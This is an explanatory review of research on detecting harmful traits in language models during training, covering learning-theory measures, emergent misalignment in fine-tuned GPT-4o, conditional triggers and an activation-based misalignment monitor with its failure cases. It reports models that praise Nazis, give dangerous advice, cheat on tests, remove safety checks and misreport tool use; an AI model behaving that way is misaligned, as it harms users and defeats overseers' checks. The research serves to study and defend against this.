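The choice of metric also doesn't explain every sudden jump in language models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures improved noticeably only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous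 measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues, who proposed the metric explanation, allowed for some genuine discontinuities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion would not count a jump if four successively larger models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most of this debate compares models of different sizes, but whether a jump is real or comes from the metric is also a question for checkpoints of one model, including in the dispute over whether models become misaligned suddenly during fine-tuning.

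Even where the argument holds, it is of limited use for early detection. A developer who knows which answer to look for can watch its probability rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, but the argument doesn't help them choose that answer or tell whether the rise will continue.

### Measures that need no knowledge of the algorithm

Several researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on first understanding the finished network. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how groups of neurons share information. Information is redundant if several neurons carry the same thing, and synergistic if it appears only when one considers them together. For $n$ variables, the measure is

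$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $Z$ is the whole group, and $Z_{-j}$ is the group without member $j$. Take two coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, but no one of them tells you anything about another, and $\Omega$ is −1 bit, which indicates synergy. For three copies of one coin toss it is +1, which indicates redundancy.

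Clauw and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. They sorted its 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and searched for the combination of clusters with the greatest synergy. With weight decay set to 0.1 or 2, synergy peaked early and the network later grokked. With weight decay at 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the network never grokked. Synergy is the right kind of signal because measuring it doesn't require knowing about the angles or frequencies the network uses. But the runs that failed to grok also had far stronger weight decay, so synergy may have reflected that setting, which the researchers already knew. A better test would be to use synergy to predict which of many runs with identical settings will grok first. Clauw and colleagues also call for statistical tests and experiments on more models.

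Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared runs with identical settings. They repeated the addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues with 40 different random starting points and recorded 14 general statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into a few typical states. Runs generalised soonest when the overall size of the weights fell by a moderate amount (1.68 standard deviations) right after memorisation. Runs with a smaller fall (0.59) or a larger one (2.08) took longer. Hu and colleagues state that they related whole runs to their outcomes and did not forecast from early steps. The signal also depends on the task. When they trained an image classifier, the weights grew throughout successful training, so a monitor that only detected shrinking weights would have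 missed this learning.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general quantity. Imagine a landscape in which each point is one complete setting of a network's weights and the height is the loss. A trained network lies near the bottom of a valley. Now take all the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly like a power of it:

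$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (The exact formula can include a logarithmic factor.) *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains it by halving $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the volume also halves, and if $\lambda$ is 10, only about a thousandth remains. A high coefficient means that the weights have to be set precisely, and a low one means that many of them can vary without affecting the results.

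Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the loss $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the region where the loss is below $\varepsilon$ is a strip whose width shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore ½, whereas it would be 1 if the data fixed both weights. In this sense $\lambda$ measures how complex a solution is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking and notes that smoothly relabelling the weights does not change the coefficient.

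The theory also suggests why learning might come in stages. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and revises it as data arrive. After $n$ examples, this learner favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss there. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 100. The simple solution wins until about 104,000 examples, when the learner switches to the complex one. Neither solution has changed at that point. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis.

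Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from the trained weights $w^*$, take many small steps that combine ordinary training with random noise, and record the loss along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the settings visited, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A further setting keeps the sampling close to $w^*$. If the loss hardly rises as the weights wander, the coefficient is low. Strictly, the coefficient exists only at a minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't, but in small models the estimates have been stable enough to use throughout training.

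### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour.

| Stage | Training steps | What the researchers found |
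|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model predicts each token from the one before it |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It uses word position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some parts begin to look back at the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | The model continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

The ability in stage 4 depends on an "induction circuit". If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text and "the" comes up again, the circuit makes "cat" more probable. The parts that would later form this circuit began to exchange information during stage 2, at least 2,000 steps before stage 4 began. Hoogland and colleagues could not yet measure any related change in the model's outputs. However, they knew which parts to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

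The coefficient itself gave no comparable warning. Its stages roughly coincided with the changes in behaviour, and a plateau in its curve is easy to recognise only after it ends. Its advantage is that it can reveal a change nobody was looking for, although researchers then have to work out what changed.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of hidden traits. A small transformer learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and the coefficient fell over the same period. This fragility was a conditional trait, so a test with typical inputs would have shown only improvement.

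### Which data shape which parts

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the same 3-million-weight model's 16 attention heads, which move information between token positions. This gives each token in its context a list of 16 numbers, and tokens that involve the heads in similar ways get similar lists. When they plotted these lists at successive checkpoints, spaces and line breaks gradually separated from other tokens, which led them to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. The overall pattern of development was similar in four separately trained models.

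A training example's effect can also depend on when the model sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. At first, learning about dogs helped the network with sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at sparrows. One example's influence on another peaked as the network began to learn a new distinction, and removing an example during its peak did more damage than removing it at other times. An audit that gives each training example a single score for the whole run could miss these changes.

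Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to decide how to change training. By giving some tokens more or less weight, they made the induction circuit form sooner or later. They also trained models to judge whether brackets match. A model could get all the training data right either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by counting whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. These methods give different answers on a string such as ")(", so models with the same training score can behave differently on new inputs. Adjusting the training data as the susceptibilities indicated changed how many models learned each method.

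### Larger models and behavioural traits

Ji and colleagues report that by November 2026, researchers had applied the local learning coefficient and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. They doubt that the standard estimates are reliable at this scale. With the usual settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the sampling no longer explores the neighbourhood of the trained model. If the settings are tight enough to prevent this, they almost entirely determine the estimate.

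Ji and colleagues used a more careful procedure on Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 saved checkpoints. They intervened on parts of the model to identify the circuit it uses to match brackets, then compared this circuit with the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 components. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component correlated with changes in how much the model depends on that component (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. Both changes also happened over the same interval, so the result offers no advance warning.

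These studies dealt mostly with skills and circuits, and none predicted a behavioural trait before a test had shown it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did examine a trait, in the 9-billion-weight reward model. Reward models score answers during reinforcement learning, and this one favoured long and heavily formatted answers. The researchers calculated how each training example affected the bias, reweighted the examples and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the better answer was plainer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer was fancier. The researchers started from a benchmark that already measured the bias, so they corrected a known trait rather than forecasting a new one.

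In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to training with rewards. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Heading for the corner is a disposition in the ordinary sense, and someone who tested the agent only with the cheese in the corner could mistake it for the intended behaviour. The coefficient rose sharply during each change of strategy, not before it.

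Traits may also be hard to detect with the coefficient because it describes the loss. A skill such as addition or continuing a pattern reduces the loss on many examples, but a tendency to give harmful answers to a few kinds of request may barely affect it. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages. Researchers can estimate the coefficient on other data, such as requests for dangerous advice, but they must already suspect the trait to know which data to choose.

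## GPT-4o fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice

Researchers at OpenAI have reported an internal signal for a harmful trait in models that still passed the behavioural test for it. They were studying emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered in early 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on two control datasets had no such effect. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching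 a class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, set out to find what such training changes inside GPT-4o.

### Bad advice in eight subjects

They first checked that the effect also occurred outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science). Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand, which would make the bleeding worse.

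The behavioural test used 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Ten concern health, and others ask how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malicious intent, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The researchers discarded answers that were garbled, off-topic, satirical or refusals, and sampled new ones.

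The original GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment, and models fine-tuned on correct answers scored at or very near 0%. Models fine-tuned on wrong advice mostly scored around 60%, with slightly higher scores on average for subtly wrong advice than for obviously wrong advice. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored about 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The misaligned versions sometimes described themselves in their reasoning as playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

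### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which had only been pretrained. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, at most 64 of which could be active on any one token. They used the same autoencoder on every fine-tuned model, so each feature always corresponded to the same direction in activation space.

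They then narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They ran the 44 test prompts through the original model and through nine misaligned ones, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features in turn, at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
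3. They tried a range of strengths for each of the 40 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten features that produced the most misalignment under this limit made the final list.

The most powerful of the ten features had only the tenth-largest rise in activation, so a ranking by activation alone would not have singled it out. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that give the model a new personality. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

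Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%. The next strongest feature, for sarcastic bad advice, raised it to 43%, and the weakest two raised it to 6%. When a prompt offered one wish, the steered model's response was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from misaligned models made them less misaligned, so the feature passes the steering test in both directions.

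The feature accounts for only part of the trait, however. On a wider set of tests, GPT-4o steered with the feature recommended illegal actions in 54% of cases but made no more factual errors than before. Models trained on bad advice recommended illegal actions and also made more factual errors, at rates of 61% to 92% across the eight datasets tested. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them can re-align the model. A monitor that tracked only features that become more active would miss these decreases.

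A further experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why training strengthens the toxic persona feature. When they steered the original model with this feature, its loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Slightly strengthening the feature makes the model better at predicting bad advice, so training on each bad example tends to strengthen it.

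### Varying the share of bad examples

The mixture experiment began with a practical question: how much of a dataset must a developer check to avoid emergent misalignment? Wang and colleagues kept the size at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was incorrect. One series of models learned from secure and insecure code, and another from correct and subtly wrong health advice. The misalignment scores were:

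| Share of incorrect examples | Code | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| 25% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

Misalignment became noticeable at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In both series, the activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples out of 6,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that monitoring features can help detect undesirable behaviour earlier than a standard behavioural test would.

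The feature's curve begins to rise at a much lower share of bad data than the misalignment curve, but this does not show that the feature rises earlier in training. Each point on the graph is a separate model that has finished its training, so the model with 5% bad data is not an earlier stage of the model with 25%. Measuring lead time would require comparing the two signals over a single training run, which the experiment did not do.

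The mixture experiment shows that the feature is more sensitive to bad training data than the 44-prompt test is, which would be useful to someone auditing a dataset. It doesn't show that the feature gives advance notice of bad behaviour. Similarly, if a drug trial gives different patients different doses, a blood test may detect changes at a dose too low to cause symptoms, but that doesn't mean patients on that dose will fall ill later. To measure advance notice, researchers have to follow one training run from checkpoint to checkpoint, as others have since done with open models.

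The experiment also does not show whether the model trained with 5% bad data had a prepared trait, because it did not compare how quickly that model and one trained only on correct answers would become misaligned under further training.

### How much the feature depends on hindsight

Among the models trained on synthetic code and advice, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. This result is less impressive because the researchers had used some of the same models to find the feature. The models trained on mixtures are a fairer test because they weren't used to find it, although their training data was of the same kinds.

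Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method had an unfair advantage because it started from a test that already revealed the misbehaviour. They therefore repeated the first step using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million features, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor who had never heard of emergent misalignment could plausibly have read descriptions of the top 100 features and become suspicious. The steering steps would still have required a test for the bad behaviour.

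The feature also misses some misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some models became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers, but the feature was not very active. One of these models, trained on harmless Python functions, scored 2% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues think that this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, but a developer relying on the feature would still have missed it.

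### Was the behaviour already there?

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still deny that the feature revealed anything before the behaviour did. The models with 5% bad data may already have been misbehaving, but too rarely for the test to detect or in ways it did not cover.

The scores don't rule out rare misbehaviour. Two of the health models with less than 25% bad advice scored 0.2%, not zero. In another experiment in the paper, a score of 0.1% came from a single ambiguous case, which suggests that each score is based on about 1,000 answers. If so, 0.2% is about two answers, too few to distinguish a rare trait from grading errors. Even a model that scored zero could misbehave up to about 0.3% of the time.

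There is better evidence that the test was too narrow. Wang and colleagues gave the code models a broader evaluation with 179 prompts. As the share of insecure code increased, the tendency to write insecure code rose above its baseline before the broader kinds of misalignment did, so a test that measured it could detect some of the behaviour sooner. They found a similar pattern in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% on the 44 prompts although its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained not to cheat. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning, but the cheating model was already misbehaving in other evaluations, where it was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks.

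Dubiński and colleagues provide the most direct support for the sceptic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then asked it eight of Betley and colleagues' standard questions. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the training data. With this instruction, misalignment was 22.3% in the model trained on 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code, the share at which Wang and colleagues had seen their feature rise.

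In another dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. A model trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes developed a conditional trait. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This does not prove that Wang and colleagues' models had a conditional trait at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with chat, so a model could learn to behave badly only when a prompt looked like a programming task. Wang and colleagues diluted it with secure code, so a model could not predict from the form of a request whether the answer would be secure or insecure. Adding the Python instruction to the 44 prompts would be an easy way to test whether their models also had this trait.

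Retraining a misaligned model on good data may not fully remove the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. It then scored about 0.1% on the standard questions, but 0.41% with the Python instruction. The raised feature may reflect misalignment that appears mainly under certain prompts, but neither group measured both the feature and the effect of such prompts in the same model.

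### One score for many behaviours

A low overall score can also hide changes in particular behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: hallucination, flattery, deception, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on insecure code should not count as broadly misaligned for writing malware.

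For each behaviour, EMERGE compares the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now shows the behaviour in every answer that counts.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 fine-tuned models, and also scored them on eight questions from Betley and colleagues. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on one dataset of bad maths answers also gave a score of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so the EMERGE prompts were not simply provoking bad behaviour in every fine-tuned model.

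The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the items, so the deception figure needs careful interpretation. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.31 means a rise to about 72%. The increase is real, but it is very different from a new trait appearing in an honest model.

Across the 104 models, the single score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift over the eight behaviours, so it is a good indicator of how much a model has changed overall. It is worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

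EMERGE did not test mixtures of good and bad data, and Domingues and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset. Their results don't establish how GPT-4o behaved when 5% of its training data was bad. However, they show that a score of zero on a short, general test is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, and this applies to the zeros in the mixture experiment. The toxic persona feature was more sensitive than one particular test, but nobody has shown that it is more sensitive than the best current behavioural tests.

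Even if the behaviour was already there, the toxic persona feature would have a practical advantage. Dubiński and colleagues found the fishing-trip failures because they knew about the fish recipes. The feature's activation rose on general prompts, so there was no need to guess what might trigger the bad behaviour.

### Narrow training may be unusually easy to read

It is also uncertain whether the signal would be as clear in a normally trained model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. Six of them were emergently misaligned. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of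 the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

where $i$ is the passage, $j$ the token position and $N$ the number of passages. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences still revealed its subject. When the researchers translated them into words, the model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering with the differences made models write text that resembled their training data.

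They then gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With the readings and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent without the readings identified only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking on every input. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only one unrelated example for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models trained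 in the usual way.

The GPT-4o mixtures were narrow. A dataset with 5% bad health advice contained 95% good health advice, so every example was about health. This narrowness may have strengthened the signal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on equally narrow datasets of only correct advice did not show the same rise in the toxic persona feature. In commercial training, 300 bad answers would be scattered among far more examples on every subject, and the mixture experiment does not show whether the feature would still rise noticeably.

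## Open models tracked checkpoint by checkpoint as they become misaligned

Open models let researchers compare internal signals with behaviour over a single training run, because anyone can save the checkpoints and read the activations. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (LLaMA 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion weights) and recorded internal signals and behavioural scores every 10 steps.

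### Seven readings at each checkpoint

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers use contrasting instructions to find directions in the chat model for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, confidence, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). They then keep these directions fixed and take all readings from one layer, where steering strongly changes the model's answers without making them incoherent.

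At each checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts through the model. One asks how to cope with a friend's betrayal, another what music the model likes, and none mentions the seven traits. The model doesn't write any answers. The researchers record how far its average activations have moved along each direction since the start of training. If $\Delta s_t^{(k)}$ is the change along trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$, the result is a "drift vector" of seven numbers:

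$$\Delta\mathbf{p}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)} \rVert}\left(\Delta s_1^{(k)}, \ldots, \Delta s_7^{(k)}\right)$$

The divisor is the length of the original model's average activation vector. This length differs by a factor of about 80 between the models, so the raw numbers are not comparable.

A regressor, a statistical model that predicts a quantity, estimates the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. Each language model has its own regressor, fitted to 12 calibration runs on that model. These runs used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with harmful requests. At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions once each, and GPT-4o graded the answers to give a measured rate for fitting the regressor. The main regressor is a random forest, which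 averages the predictions of many decision trees. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%, and a checkpoint counts as dangerous when the measured rate does.

Most of the drift lay along a single line. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, one combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation between calibration runs. Models further along this line were less harmless and helpful, and more power-seeking. But distance along it is not enough to identify a misaligned model. Two LLaMA runs ended up equally far along the line, although their full sets of seven readings differed. The one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, and the one trained on subtly wrong advice gave 29.2%.

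### How accurate the monitor was

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 36 further runs, using three datasets that the regressors had not seen. One contained risky financial advice, another subtly wrong professional advice, and the third number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. The alternatives did worse:

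| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the adapter's weight changes, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Distance along the main line of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
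| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The autoencoder result is weak evidence about larger autoencoders, such as the one with 2.1 million features in which OpenAI found its toxic persona feature. The poor result for training loss is more informative, because developers already monitor loss. Loss measures how well a model has learned its training examples, whether they are good or bad.

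The choice of directions matters. With seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. The trait names are a less reliable guide to what each direction measures, because a monitor that used only the honesty direction missed just 2.8%, and the most useful traits differed from one language model to another. It is safer to treat the seven trait readings as a joint measurement than as separate measures of honesty, harmlessness and so on.

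The headline figures also depend on favourable conditions. A different regressor, gradient-boosted trees, missed about as few dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. The two regressors had performed about equally well on the calibration runs, so a developer could easily have picked the worse one. All 12 test runs that stayed safe to the end used the number sequences, which barely changed the models' activations, so these runs were easy to recognise as safe.

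The two dangerous test datasets contained bad advice, like the medical advice used for calibration. When the researchers left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. However, the calibration and test data need not share a subject. A monitor calibrated without any advice data, but with stories that endorse reckless sports, missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints across all the advice datasets. The regressor mainly seems to need enough examples of that model being misaligned.

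### Why an accurate monitor gave almost no warning

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the measured misalignment rate eventually exceeded 6%. The monitor raised its alarm before that point in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps.

The design should produce this result. The regressor learns to estimate the current checkpoint's misalignment rate, so a perfect regressor's estimate would cross 6% exactly when the actual rate did. Its AUROC would be 1 and its lead time would be zero in every run.

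All nine of the monitor's errors were in timing. The five false alarms came shortly before the behaviour crossed the threshold, in the four runs where the alarm was early. The four missed checkpoints were the first dangerous checkpoints in the four runs where the alarm was late. A monitor that warned the developer exactly 10 steps ahead in all 24 runs would be better, but it would have had 24 false positives instead of 5, a rate of almost 10%, and would have looked worse in the table.

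When the checkpoints are pooled, the score also depends mostly on easy cases. Each run had 13 checkpoints, and in the runs that became dangerous, only about four were still safe on average. The rest came after the crossing, when recognising misalignment is useful for screening but too late for a warning. One of the four safe checkpoints was the untrained model at step 0, where the drift is zero by definition. The longest possible lead in a typical run was therefore perhaps 30 steps, and the longest lead achieved in any run was 20.

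The early alarms clustered in certain combinations of model and training data. The monitor was 10 steps early in all three runs of LLaMA on risky financial advice, but 10 steps late in all three runs of Gemma on subtly wrong advice. A developer fine-tuning a model on new data would not know whether to expect an early or a late alarm.

Even these small leads and lags may partly reflect noise in the behavioural test. If all 72 answers count, at least 5 must be misaligned for a checkpoint to exceed 6%. Assuming independent answers, a model with a true misalignment rate of 10% would give 4 or fewer misaligned answers about 14% of the time, and would then count as safe for another 10 steps. More answers per checkpoint would make the timing more reliable.

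The monitor is therefore best understood as a low-computation way to measure a trait the model already has. These results show no sign that it detects a trait that is prepared but not yet present. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it for screening, where it requires less computation than the behavioural test. Reading activations takes one pass over each prompt, whereas the behavioural test requires full answers and two grading calls for each answer. A developer could run the monitor at every checkpoint and the behavioural test only after an alarm. To get advance warning from the same readings, researchers could train the regressor to predict the misalignment rate 20 or 30 steps later. The recorded runs would allow this, but the study did not try it.

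### Benign training, new models and bad starting points

Harmless fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations, so the monitor has to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with the stories about reckless sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt, then trained every model on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 matching safe ones. Only the content of the answers differed. The reckless stories led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and the safe ones led to rates below 0.5%.

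The safe stories caused substantial drift in some models. In LLaMA, they caused 72% as much drift as the reckless stories, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. These results are good evidence that the monitor responds to more than fine-tuning in general. It was least reliable for Qwen, where misalignment stayed close to the 6% threshold and the monitor missed 4 of the 8 dangerous checkpoints.

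The monitor transferred unpredictably to larger models. The researchers calibrated it on the four small models and applied it to two models with 14 billion weights. For Phi-4, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 7.4% of the safe ones. For the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration models included a smaller Qwen 2.5 and no Phi model. After the researchers refitted the regressor to calibration runs of the larger Qwen, the monitor missed 9 of the 55 (16.4%) and raised no false alarms. Refitting requires deliberately misaligning the new model in several trial runs and testing every checkpoint, which would take a lot of computation for a very large model.

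Changing the training method also caused problems. The main experiments trained small adapters, and the readings moved gradually over about 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the readings levelled off within 10 steps. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones because it underestimated their misalignment. When readings move this fast, checkpoints 10 steps apart would be too infrequent to give any early warning.

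In longer runs of 626 steps, harmless drift had more time to build up, and an alarm based only on distance along the main line flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from harmless training. Adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm the step number fixed this. The alarm then flagged every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs and at most 2.8% of the safe ones.

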